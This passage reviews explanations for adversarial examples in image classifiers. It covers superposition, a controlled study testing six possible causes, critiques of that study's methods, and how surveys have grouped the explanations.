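The certificates for ImageNet images contradict the claim that robustness is impossible in high dimensions, but they don't contradict the theorems behind it, because photographs don't meet the theorems' assumptions. Similarly, the results of Yang and colleagues rule out small networks as the reason CIFAR-10 classifiers fail, but they don't contradict the law of robustness.

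Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. The averaging classifier has no hidden layer and is still almost completely vulnerable, so superposition is not necessary for vulnerability. It could still be the main cause in networks with hidden layers. It could also work together with non-robust features, if networks pack the faint patterns into overlapping directions. Both explanations predict that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on the same data, so transfer alone does not favor either one.

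### A controlled comparison of causes

Most of the experiments so far tested one explanation at a time. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tested six possible causes in one study, changing one factor in each experiment and attacking the resulting classifiers with the fast gradient sign method. They chose this weak attack because a strong one might have reduced every classifier's accuracy to zero and hidden the differences between them.

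| Possible cause | What they changed | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Weight decay in an MNIST network | No clear effect on accuracy; lower confidence with more decay |
| Probabilities that must add up to 1 | Gave each class an independent probability | Lower confidence; accuracy better below an ε of about 0.1 and worse above it |
| Linearity and the sum of 1 together | Replaced the last layer with units that respond to nearby templates | Higher accuracy, lower confidence |
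| Regions stretched to reach hard examples | Removed CIFAR-10 images that ten shallow networks all misclassified | Higher accuracy, with a slight loss on clean images |
| Too many classes | Trained on two to ten MNIST digits | Lower accuracy with more classes |
| Geometry of the classes | Compared three datasets with 11 classes each | Higher accuracy when classes were further apart relative to their spread |

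Two of these experiments controlled for the amount of training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a second control network trained on a set with the same number of images removed at random, so the benefit of removing hard images does not come from having fewer images. In the digit experiment, one series of networks always had 10,000 training images, so the amount of data does not explain the trend.

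The geometry experiment used a ResNet-50 and the same number of images for each of three datasets. The classes in the first were 11 photo-editing styles, so pictures of different classes could show the same scene. The classes in the second were 11 ImageNet categories. In the third, each class was one of 11 brightness bands, such as 0 to 23 for the darkest, and every pixel was random within its band. Robustness was lowest for the styles and highest for the bands, but robustness for the bands fell when the researchers made them overlap.

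Li, Fan and colleagues concluded that geometric factors are the more direct causes, while statistical factors magnify the problem, especially by raising the network's confidence in wrong answers. The evidence for this ranking is limited. The six experiments used different datasets and networks, so their effect sizes cannot be compared. The paper lists non-robust features among earlier explanations, but they are not one of the six causes tested.

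The linearity test is also indirect. Weight decay makes weights smaller, which by itself lowers confidence, but a network with small weights can be just as linear. The response of the template units becomes nearly flat far from every template, so a single gradient step may fail because the gradient gives little guidance, even if an adversarial example is close. A stronger attack, or one that doesn't use gradients, would show whether the boundary had moved.

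Distances between classes don't show whether a robust classifier exists in the averaging problem either. Two inputs with different labels are on average only 0.1% further apart than two with the same label, yet a classifier that uses the strong coordinate can still be 95% accurate under ℓ∞ attack. The ratio of distances treats all coordinates alike, while a classifier can use some and ignore others.

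The paper usefully points out that, to demonstrate a suspected cause of vulnerability, researchers should show both that removing it improves robustness and that strengthening it makes robustness worse. The comparison of styles, categories and bands showed both effects, and Stevinson and colleagues later did the same for superposition in toy networks.

### How surveys have sorted the explanations

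A survey by Serban and colleagues arranged these explanations roughly by date, from low-probability pockets to the data and computation that robust training requires. They included Rozsa and colleagues' proposal that gradients fade once a network classifies its training images correctly, so training stops before it has pushed the decision boundary away from those images. They found no study that linked non-robust features to the geometry of the image manifold, and they considered the evidence too weak to show that adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

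In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) sorted explanations by the kind of perturbation. One group covers perturbations made for a single image, another covers universal perturbations, where one fixed pattern fools a network on most images, and a third covers non-robust features and other sources. This separates ideas that belong together. In the averaging problem, the perturbation for a single input is already universal apart from its sign, and it works by changing non-robust features. The survey cites a similar finding by Jetley and colleagues, that a network is vulnerable along the same directions it uses to classify accurately. Akhtar and colleagues judged that many of the hypotheses fail to generalise and that the rest often conflict.

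In *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) reduced the list to four explanations: low-probability regions, linearity, examples off the manifold, and the geometry of the manifold. They also found no consensus. They did not include non-robust features, although training on relabelled data had by then produced some of the strongest evidence in the field. All four explanations describe where adversarial examples lie or how a network responds to them. The classifiers with weak and useless coordinates show that such descriptions can be the same even when the causes differ.
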